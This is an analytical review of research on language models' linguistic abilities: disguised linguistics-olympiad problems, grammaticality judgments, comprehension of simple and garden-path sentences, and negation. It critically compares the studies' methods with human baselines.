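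Swapping letters at random would ruin many of the puzzles. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after e or i, "-suz" after o or u, "-süz" after ö or ü, and "-sız" after a or ı. A solver can work out this pattern only if the vowels stay in their pairs. The researchers therefore wrote rules for each problem that allowed pairs to be swapped without splitting them. They also removed the names of the languages and made up to six disguised versions of each problem. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still worked.

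The best score was about 59% on the original problems and 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored the 48%, and the study tested no models from 2026. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst result on each problem across its different spellings, GPT-5 scored 29%. Scores fell most for well-known languages, with average drops of 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one.

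Most of this probably reflects knowledge of the languages, not memory of the olympiad's answers. Without the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right but only 2% of the disguised ones. It translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it knew Welsh. Disguising the problems also lowered scores on five from 2025 that nobody had yet published online, from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o. Knowing the language is a problem for a test of reasoning, but it is a fair advantage in a test of language ability.

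Unfamiliar spelling is also harder for people. In a trial with 172 participants and six of the easier problems, people scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same problems, models lost 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models lost only 5.8. There is therefore no sign that reasoning models depend more on familiarity than people do on easy problems. The trial did not include the harder problems, where knowledge of a language seemed to help models most.

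*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports larger losses on disguised logic questions, averaging between 41% and 49% of the original performance across four tasks. But some of the disguises add work. In one, the solver has to remember that Venus stands for 2 and Mars for 4. A drop on such a question reflects both the less familiar wording and the extra step.

### New proofs and new puzzles

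Testing a model on unsolved problems rules out recall more firmly than disguising known ones, because there is no existing solution to remember. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, describes the proofs. They concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers much as the better-known determinant is. They show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called this the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now".

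No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, because they did not yet exist. Both also have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so neither a persuasive style nor a cue in the question could explain the result. Language models can therefore do more than repeat what they have read. A new proof can still use known lemmas and techniques, as human proofs do, and remembering those is part of the skill.

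The proofs are much weaker evidence about everyday language. A mathematician starts from definitions that settle what counts as a correct step, while a speaker has to infer the rules from examples and often the meaning from context. A system that can prove a theorem about permanents can still misjudge a rare sentence. The proofs also don't show how much model size alone contributed.

New linguistics puzzles address this question more directly, and models have improved quickly on them. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, the blogger yongzx (2025) tried that year's problems and answered no. A year later, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on previously unpublished problems from the 2026 international contest, and members of the official jury graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above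 the gold-medal threshold of 70 and enough for fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A combination of four open models with around 30 billion parameters scored 20.3, even though the researchers picked its best answer to each task by checking the solutions.

Knowing more about the languages did not guarantee a higher score on the puzzles. Kimi K2.6 scored 83% on a multiple-choice quiz about the five languages and their words, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69%, but on the puzzles Claude scored 75 and Kimi 45 when marked automatically. Removing the languages' names and background lowered Claude's score by 3 points, which was within the noise. Only Yélî Dnye showed a reliable average loss, and its name gives away part of an answer because "dnye" means "language".

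Sánchez and colleagues also argue that scale did not decide the results, because contest entries built on a 14-billion-parameter model beat some models twice that size. That comparison used automatic marking, which gives credit for partly matching strings. The top entry scored 19.8 under automatic marking but only 5.9 from the jury, so its lead over larger models is poor evidence that a small model can do the task.

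The jury noticed that human contestants tended to build one compact analysis of a language, while models explained each task separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. The prompts had asked for separate explanations, which may account for some of this. The prompts are a less likely explanation for the models' failure in Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, where no model isolated the "-a-" that marks verbs in the non-recent past, although some people did. Even so, the parts of the problems that contestants found hard were often hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.57.

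## Do larger models judge grammar as people do?

Linguistics puzzles test how well a solver can work out an unfamiliar language. To study a language that people already speak, linguists more often ask speakers for grammaticality judgments, which are judgments of whether a sentence is well formed. Some sentences are hard to judge. "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won was stolen later" is grammatical, and means that the athlete won the trophy and someone later stole it. Without "won", the sentence is missing a verb, but many readers don't notice.

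### Forty sentences, ten times each

In the final version of their study of scale, published in July 2025, Dentella and colleagues tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on 40 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. Ten sentences, like the one about the trophy, tested centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. Ten tested whether words such as "themselves" match what they refer to. Ten tested comparisons, such as "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", which sounds fine but doesn't make sense. The last ten tested words such as "ever", which need a negative word in the right place.

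The researchers asked each chatbot "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, in random order, which gave them 400 answers per chatbot. They compared the best chatbot, ChatGPT-4, with 80 native speakers from an earlier experiment.

| Measure | ChatGPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all sentences | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| Right answers, grammatical sentences | 93.5% | Lower |
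| Right answers, ungrammatical sentences | 67% | Higher |
| Chance that an answer differs from the last one about the same sentence | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Answers out of ten that differ from the majority answer | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The 67% follows from the two figures above it. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did no better than chance on ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that model size matters, but that even ChatGPT-4 is not sensitive to grammar in the way people are.

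The pattern of right and wrong answers does not establish this. ChatGPT-4 might distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences as well as people do but be more likely to accept doubtful ones. It would then do better than people on grammatical sentences and worse on ungrammatical ones, which is what happened. It answered yes 63% of the time, although only half the sentences were grammatical.

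People also tend to accept certain ungrammatical sentences, called grammatical illusions. The sentences for three of the four phenomena come from research on these illusions.

The wavering is weak evidence too. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, following the model's probabilities. If a chatbot gives its preferred answer with probability p, two answers in a row will differ with probability

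2 × p × (1 − p)

If p were the same for every sentence, a rate of 12.5% would mean giving the preferred answer 93% of the time, and 9.6% would mean 95%. A chatbot set to always give its most probable answer would change its answers much less often, even if its grammar were no better. When Dentella and colleagues counted only the majority answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people. The difference in the last row of the table was not significant either.

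In their preprint, Dentella and colleagues reported that ChatGPT-4 got slightly worse at judging ungrammatical sentences as the sentences were repeated, while people improved. The published analysis found no significant difference in how repetition affected ChatGPT-4 and people, although the discussion still mentions ChatGPT-4's decline.

The human figures probably cover all eight phenomena from the earlier experiment, while ChatGPT-4's cover only the four in the 2025 study. Dentella and colleagues had chosen those four because earlier models did poorly on them. In the earlier experiment, each person judged only one phenomenon, with ten people for each, so only 40 of the 80 people can have judged those four. Those 40 people and ChatGPT-4 would supply 440 data points for the last row of the table, but the published test of the difference in that row has 766 degrees of freedom, which requires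 more data.

### Can three chatbots show an effect of size?

The two smaller chatbots performed about equally, so the only evidence for an effect of size is ChatGPT-4's lead over them, and ChatGPT-4 differed from them in more than size. Dentella and colleagues give its size as 1.5 trillion parameters, but OpenAI never published a figure. Even if it was the largest of the three, nobody can use this unconfirmed number to calculate how much a given increase in size improves accuracy.

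ChatGPT-4 may even have seen the test, because Dentella and colleagues had put ChatGPT-3.5's results online before they tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard in September 2023. They argue that seeing the sentences should have helped, so the remaining errors are stronger evidence that ChatGPT-4 falls short of people. That argument is fair, but exposure could also explain part of ChatGPT-4's improvement, which weakens the claim about size. Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Bard had the same opportunity to see the test and did not benefit noticeably.

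They predict that more training data will probably reduce the differences from people but not remove them. This is supported by the fact that the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences did not differ significantly among the three chatbots. Still, accuracy on ungrammatical sentences rose from no better than chance to 67% in one step, and we cannot tell from one step where the improvement will stop. Testing the prediction would require several models of different sizes with the same training text and post-training.

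### Asking for a judgment or measuring a probability

The dispute started with an earlier experiment. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave 80 sentences to two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and to the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, and asked whether each was grammatical. The models were right 57% of the time on average, little better than the 50% they would have scored by always answering yes. They answered yes 75% of the time. The model that did so most often, davinci3, answered yes 89% of the time, accepting nearly all the grammatical sentences and more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones.

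People were much better than the models at rejecting ungrammatical sentences. Number agreement, as in "the key to the cabinets is", was the only phenomenon on which the models did so reliably. Dentella and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to learn from words that tend to occur together, whereas the other phenomena depend more on sentence structure.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar, because the model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They instead built minimal pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs only in the feature being tested, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

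The trophy sentence shows how the two methods differ. Dentella and colleagues would ask about the version without "won" ten times and count every yes as an error. Hu and colleagues would multiply the probabilities of the words in each version and compare the results. Everything up to "hired" is the same, so only the ending matters. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Ending | "won" | "was" | "stolen" | Product |
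|---|---|---|---|---|
| "won was stolen later" | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| "was stolen later" | not present | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

If "later" is equally probable in both, the grammatical version is 2.5 times as probable and the model passes. But the grammatical version has an extra word, which lowers its probability. If the model had given "stolen" a probability of 0.01 in the second version, the ungrammatical version would have been four times as probable.

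On the minimal pairs, the two GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding. People also struggled with centre embedding, scoring 47.1% in the original experiment. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, as measured by the models' probabilities, the less often people tended to accept it (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67).

Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the answers that Dentella and colleagues' test treats as correct. The test counts "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves" as ungrammatical, but "themselves" can refer to one person for some speakers. The participants fell into two groups, one that rejected such sentences and one that accepted them all, which looks more like a difference in dialect than a lapse of attention. The test also counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical,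 but 43% of participants disagreed.

This matters for the 2025 study because two of its four phenomena are centre embedding and the use of words such as "themselves". If the right answers are disputed or people perform at chance, accuracy is a poor measure of how closely a model's judgments match people's.

Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while models could answer freely. They gave four models the same instructions as people. The bias towards yes disappeared in all except davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concluded that the negative results from 2023 "should be strongly qualified".

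The original team disagreed. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) pointed out that people had judged single sentences, while the models only had to rank two. If probability measures grammaticality, there should be a cut-off that separates good sentences from bad ones. They found that the best possible cut-off in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, which was about as poor as the models' answers to direct questions.

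They also found odd scoring decisions. One model, asked to reply with C or N, answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted this as correct. When such replies count as errors, people do better than both GPT-3 models but still worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

These details reflect a disagreement about what a fair test is. In the 2025 paper, Dentella and colleagues describe a "human-like paradox" in which supporters call models human-like but reject a test that works well for humans. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a chatbot's explicit judgments are human. It is less convincing against the narrower claim that a network has learned a grammatical rule, because a network could follow the rule without being able to answer questions about it.

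### When is a pair of sentences a fair test?

A grammatical sentence is not always more probable than an ungrammatical one. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but was very improbable when he wrote it. In January 2026, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues set out formally when comparing probabilities is valid, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*

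They assume that a writer begins with a message m and then either expresses it grammatically or makes an error. The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here g records whether the writer followed the grammar. If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message. The probability of a sentence with one error is roughly

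(ε / K) × P(m)

where ε is the chance of making an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could make.

Suppose writers make an error in one sentence out of 100, and ten errors are equally likely. Any particular error then has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If two sentences express the same message, the message's probability, P(m), cancels out, and the grammatical sentence is about 1,000 times as probable. But if the ungrammatical sentence expresses a message 10,000 times as common, it will be about ten times as probable as the grammatical one, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly.

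Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but people write about an unnamed man much more often than about someone called Cordelia. Even a one-letter difference can change how likely the message is. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

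This explains why Leivada and colleagues could not find a good cut-off, and why a larger model should not be expected to provide one. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would assign higher probability to common messages than to rare ones, so some ungrammatical sentences would always rank above some grammatical ones.

The argument may also explain the exception for centre embedding. It works best when errors are rare, and Hu and colleagues mention in a footnote that errors may be more common in sentences with several nested clauses. If writers left out the athlete's verb as often as they included it, a perfect predictor would give both versions the same probability.

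They tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the theory predicts, when the grammatical sentence in a pair was more probable, its ungrammatical partner tended to be more probable too. Differences in probability also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. In English, this relationship weakened when the two sentences were less similar in meaning, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

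The researchers also mixed all the English sentences together and tried five ways of scoring them by probability. No method got above 0.75 at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, on the usual scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On matched pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time, which is good evidence of some grammatical knowledge but well below the near-perfect results of 2024. The English models were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3, with 70 billion, but the researchers did not set out to measure the effect of size.

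The theory does not show that a model treats grammatical errors differently from other things that make a sentence improbable. Leivada, Montero and colleagues tested this on eight open models in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025). They changed the ending of sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" to "water cold", which is ungrammatical, "cold tears", which is strange, or "cold laptops", which makes no sense.

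They reasoned that if probability measures grammaticality, the models should give the ungrammatical ending the lowest probability. But the models gave the nonsensical endings a lower probability, and the strange endings about the same probability as the ungrammatical one. So a low probability alone doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. This fits the theory of Hu and colleagues, since people rarely want to express a message like "a glass of cold laptops". A test of word order knowledge should instead compare "cold water" with "water cold", which express the same message.

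Looking inside the network may get around the problem. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to recognise grammatical sentences from a model's internal activity. The probe did better than probability on both minimal pairs and single sentences, so the network seems to hold information about grammar that its probabilities do not show clearly. Because the researchers trained the probe to find this information, the result does not show whether the model uses it when answering a question.

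### Giving models the same help as people

Giving language models a small amount of help can reverse the result of a comparison with people. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) reexamined earlier studies in which people handled nested clauses more reliably than models. The people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received no examples.

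Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt with much less material than the people's training. The models then consistently did better than people, even on sentences with more levels of nesting than the people had seen. The improvement did not depend on the particular structures or words in the prompt. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may at first have been no better than chance on the difficult sentences.

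This is strong evidence that the earlier gap came from the test conditions. A prompt that short is unlikely to have taught the models the grammar of nested clauses, so it probably showed them what the task was. Models may still process such sentences differently from people, since a model can look back at every word.

The experiments by Dentella and colleagues have a similar imbalance. Each person judged ten sentences testing one phenomenon, ten times each, plus a few simple sentences to check their attention. The chatbots got the sentences for all the phenomena mixed together. People therefore had much more opportunity to notice what the sentences had in common, which may be why they improved with repetition. But the typical participant finished 110 sentences in about nine minutes, or about five seconds per sentence, which is little time to judge a sentence like the one about the trophy.

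The demands of a grammar test, like the format of MMLU, can make the effect of model size look larger than it is. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Hu and Frank showed that extra task demands can hide what a model can do, particularly if the model is smaller.

### Results from newer models

Models available in 2026 make few mistakes on ordinary grammar. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of whether language models can replace language teachers, tested models on 15 sentences containing 39 grammatical errors. GPT-5 handled all 39 correctly, and five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, handled 38 correctly. The few misses were defensible, such as writing "The researcher" instead of "A researcher".

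This test is too easy to show an effect of scale, because GPT-4o, from 2024, also got 38. It also doesn't compare models with people, and correcting learners' mistakes is much easier than noticing a missing verb in a nested clause. Test conditions mattered here too. When the researchers limited GPT-5 to 1,500 tokens per answer, it used them all on reasoning and returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences, including five that tested vocabulary. With 4,096 tokens, it answered 19.

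Models are also likely to perform best in English. In the experiment with made-up nouns, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* found that models were more accurate in languages with more speakers and more text online.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 40-sentence test on models from 2026. Reusing the sentences would not settle the question, because they have been online since 2023 and newer models may have trained on them. A better test would use new sentences, give people and models the same instructions and practice, and ask both to judge single sentences as well as pairs.

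## Do larger models understand simple sentences as people do?

In a 2024 study, Dentella and colleagues switched from testing grammaticality judgments to testing comprehension, partly because critics had objected to their earlier tests. A comprehension test only requires a model to work out what a sentence says, not to comment on the sentence. The researchers kept the wording simple, so a system that really parses text should have had little trouble with it.

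### Who deceived whom?

The 40 items use common verbs and three or five names, with no pronouns or negation. The right answer is yes for half of them. In one item, the sentence is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. She did, but a system that took the first name in each clause as the deceiver would get this wrong, because the second clause is passive.

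The researchers tested seven chatbots on every item, mostly in December 2023. They presented each item three times with no limit on the length of the answer and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people, each of whom answered half the items three times.

As a group, the chatbots did no better than chance, but their scores varied widely. Bard scored below chance, Mixtral scored at chance, Llama 2 and Falcon both scored 66%, and ChatGPT-4 scored 83%. People scored about 90%. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did no better than Llama 2, another open model with 70 billion, though the two also differed in training.

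Dentella and colleagues point out that even ChatGPT-4 did worse than the 51 of 400 people who made no mistakes, but the other 349 people also did worse than those 51.

They also argue that the chatbots' errors were unlike people's. People gave one-word answers even when they were free to write more, whereas most chatbots wrote explanations even when told not to, and some of these explanations were contradictory. This is weak evidence about comprehension, because post-training encourages full answers and a participant with 60 questions to answer has good reason to be brief.

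The content of some errors is more informative. One item was the sentence "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", followed by the question of whether someone read to Franck. Gemini replied that it couldn't be sure without knowing more, such as what John was reading. GPT-3, asked about "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", offered a correction that kept most of the words but had the nurse hiring the patient. In the original, the clinic hired the nurse and the nurse admitted the patient. Dentella and colleagues suggest that models lack an operation for combining meanings. These examples fit that idea, but a few striking errors from early chatbots don't show how common such errors were.

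### Should people be allowed to reread?

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, argued that the study had overestimated people and underestimated chatbots. They gave the same items to 120 new people. Half saw the statements and the question together, while the other half could not go back to the statements once the question appeared. In the journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the team added GPT-5.

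| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |
| People in the original study | About 90% |
| New participants who could reread | 85.2% |
| ChatGPT-4, one-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon, one-word answers | 76% |
| New participants who could not reread | 73.0% |

Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the original human score was higher than their 85.2% because it included two very easy attention checks, which made up 5% of the questions. Dentella and colleagues say they left these checks out. Even with perfect answers, including them would have raised a score of 89.5% only to 90%. Practice may be a better explanation, because the original participants saw every question three times.

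Rakshit and colleagues think the group that could not reread is the better comparison. People usually take in language once and go back only when they don't understand, so they see searching a text for the answer as closer to solving a puzzle. But they acknowledge that models have the whole text available.

That difference is a serious problem if we want to know whether models can parse these sentences as well as people. A person who cannot reread has to remember up to five names and who did what to each of them, so memory probably accounts for much of the 12-point drop. The people who could reread had the same information as the chatbot, and they beat ChatGPT-4 by about four points. Their score is the fairer benchmark for parsing, though the lower score is more relevant to how well people follow such statements in conversation.

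The choice matters only for the older chatbots, because o1-mini and GPT-5 beat both groups.

### What if Donna kissed her back?

Another item pairs the sentence "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" with the question of whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is no, because the only kiss described is Molly kissing Donna. But people who are kissed often kiss back, and Dentella and colleagues accept that some participants may have answered yes for this reason. Rakshit and colleagues count 40% of the items as questions about kissing, hugging or greeting, which are usually mutual.

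People made more errors on these items in all three groups. In the original data, the effect was large enough to lower a person's accuracy from 95% to about 78%. Bard and Gemini showed a similar or slightly larger effect, so some of the models' errors may have come from the same reasonable guess that people made.

That explanation should apply only to items where the right answer is no. If Alice kissed Mary, then someone kissed Mary, whether or not Mary kissed Alice back. The published analysis groups the items by verb, not by right answer, so it doesn't test this prediction.

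Rakshit and colleagues also asked 350 people to check how the original team had marked the chatbots' 840 longer answers. They counted a mark as mistaken if at least 80% of its checkers disagreed with it. By this standard, the original team had marked 191 correct answers wrong and 54 incorrect answers right. Correcting these marks would raise the chatbots' average by 16 percentage points. For about 38% of the answers, however, the checkers did not reach 80% agreement either way. Long answers are evidently hard to mark, which is a good reason to rely more on the one-word answers.

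The strongest evidence in the reanalysis concerns Llama 2. The researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" after each of the 40 items, and the right answer was always more probable. The same model had scored 66% as a chatbot, so its original answers understated what it could extract from the text. The conversation may have contributed to the lower score. Rakshit and colleagues infer that the original team asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, and a chatbot may respond to a repeated question as if its last answer was wrong.

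### Do reasoning models settle the matter?

o1-mini and GPT-5 got perfect scores, so current methods can produce systems that answer these questions correctly, although the items were already online when the team tested GPT-5. The improvement may not have come from size. OpenAI sells its "mini" models as small and cheap, and o1-mini differs from ChatGPT-4 in that OpenAI trained it to reason before answering.

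Several of the original researchers remain unconvinced. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave 26 prompts to o3-mini, another small reasoning model, set to high reasoning effort. The model did well on some basic tasks, such as deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but failed many of the harder ones. Repeating the prompts three times gave similar results.

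One test began with "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". It means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The model accepted it. Murphy and colleagues then invented the word "glart", which could be a noun for a group of aliens or a verb meaning "please", and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". This has one word too many for the same pattern, but the model accepted both it and an eight-word version.

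Linguists often use the sentence about dogs, so the model may have known it without having learned the pattern. But a model that accepted every such string would give the same answers. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed to include the correct five-word "glart" sentence and an incorrect sentence about dogs.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, object that the question is unclear. The prompt doesn't indicate that "glart" is a verb, whether it takes an object, or whether its subject pleases someone or is pleased. They are professional linguists and were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer when they tried the question on it, but warned that the answer might depend on how the verb worked. They say they don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts, and admit that they picked an especially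 odd one to criticise. They also quote the string with five words instead of six, so Claude may have seen a slightly different question.

People share some of the model's other failures. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", a grammatical illusion like the sentence about Sandra's sister. In the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, people rated a similar sentence about visits to Russia 4.85 out of 7 for grammaticality on average, but gave "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which linguists consider grammatical, only 2.08. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for their own prompts, so they were mostly comparing the model with linguists' analyses.

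Their judgments can be generous too. They count "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as grammatical because Saul could be a pet or a painting, and they mark the model wrong for rejecting it. In that set of 16 sentences, the model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but wrongly rejected three of the other five. The chatbots of 2023 had the opposite bias, towards saying yes.

Murphy and colleagues also asked the model for a complex sentence that was definitely ungrammatical, and it wrote one that was surreal but grammatical. This failure is harder to excuse, because a person could simply have listed random words. They conclude that models are reaching a limit that more computing power alone will not easily overcome. Their experiment cannot support this, because they tested only one small model and did not vary its size or training.

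Claude's better answer doesn't show that size is the solution either, because Claude Opus 4.6 and o3-mini come from different companies and had different training. Tests that change only how much a model reasons are more informative.

### Sentences that mislead people too

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to assume that the man hunted the deer, then have to reconsider when they reach "ran". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and models whether the man hunted the deer, and counted "no" as correct. They also varied the order of the clauses, the animal or person, and the verb.

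| Sentence | People answering correctly | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13% | 15% |
| The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted | 20% | 22% |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | 48% | 36% |
| The child ran into the woods while the man hunted | 56% | 55% |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | 30% | 20% |
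| The dog barked loudly while the boy washed | 64% | 46% |

The scores are averages over many sentences of each type. People again read one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. They were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as whether the deer ran into the woods.

Changing the order of the clauses made little difference to the deer sentence, so most of the supposed errors on it had another cause. A man is hunting and a deer is running away, so it is natural to conclude that he is hunting the deer. The researchers acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". The washing sentences are a better test, because "the boy washed" with no object means that he washed himself. On these sentences, the garden path lowered people's scores by 33 points and Gemma's by 26.

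Models also struggled when the researchers asked them to split each sentence into two. The right result for the first sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models they scored got over 90% of the reordered sentences right but did worse on the garden paths. Since the models could handle the reordered version, their errors came from trouble with the grammar, not from guessing what the man was probably hunting.

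In their later study of 31 models, Amouyal and colleagues found that size had no clear effect on accuracy. Among models answering without reasoning, some larger ones did much worse on garden-path sentences. Qwen's accuracy fell from 45.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 19.5% with 14 billion, and Llama's fell from 60.3% with 11 billion to 33.3% with 90 billion. People scored 25.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the larger models were usually choosing the misleading answer, as people did.

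This makes the models more like people, although it would count as a loss of ability if we scored only right answers. Their ranking of the seven sentence types by difficulty also came closer to the human ranking as the models grew. The closest match was o4-mini, with a correlation of 0.93, although that figure is based on only seven types.

Reasoning had a much larger effect on GPT-5. It averaged 46.8% on the four types of garden path with low reasoning effort and about 88% with high effort, gaining 29 to 55 points on each type. The network was the same both times, so the gain came from its training to reason, not its size. The smallest Qwen, which did worse overall with reasoning, lost 28 to 51 points on each type.

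Amouyal and colleagues suggest that garden paths are harder for models than nested clauses because they require giving up a wrong interpretation, whereas nested clauses mainly require memory. They have not tested this idea, but it would explain why GPT-5 scored 93.7% on the other three sentence types even with low effort.

One of those types is the depth-charge sentence, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that we should not ignore head injuries, but its literal meaning is that we can ignore them all. People gave the literal answer 28% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 83%. GPT-5 is therefore more accurate than people by the test's standard, but arguably worse at guessing what a speaker meant.

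### Negation in newer models

GPT-5's success with that sentence is surprising because language models have handled negation poorly for years. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes Truong and colleagues' 2023 tests of GPT-3 and related models. Larger models were no better at detecting a negation, and sometimes worse, and only instruction tuning helped.

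In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models ranked the right continuation higher 92–97% of the time without the negation, but only 45–58% of the time with it. Yet adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction for at least 95% of prompts. If a model gives "frog" 100 times the probability of "mammal" without "not" and twice the probability with it, "not" has clearly had an effect, even though the model's answer is still wrong.

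The researchers traced many of the errors to attention heads in the later layers, which favoured words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" came before it. When they stopped these heads from using information from most earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. In saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then partly recovered, much as small models get worse at agreement before they get better.

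More recent models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60.3%. The rest of the time, they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid".

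Size helped in one family, Google's Gemma 3. The model with 4 billion parameters changed its answer 39.1% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the 12-billion model and 62.6% for the 27-billion model. GPT-3's results stayed flat or worsened with size, although all three Gemma models had also undergone instruction tuning.

These questions are strange enough that someone who heard one might suspect a slip of the tongue. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna itself to check that the negated questions were clear and had kept the intended meaning. It apparently interpreted them well enough for that job, yet it ignored the negation in about half of its own answers. As with Llama 2's answers about deceiving and kissing, a wrong answer may not mean that the model cannot interpret the text. GPT-5's results on garden-path sentences also suggest that more reasoning could change such scores a great deal.

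Yoon and colleagues think that models process negation differently from people. According to the psychological studies they cite, people use the original answer to work out what to exclude. The models instead weakened the original answer and strengthened a default alternative, such as "Paris". This often failed when the model was very confident in the original answer, although knowing the answer well should make it easier to avoid. Zhou and colleagues also found weakening, but a second process was more prominent, in which the network represents the negated idea, so that "not a gas" becomes something like "solid". They point to neuroscience research suggesting that people do something similar. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so it remains unclear how far the human and artificial processes differ.

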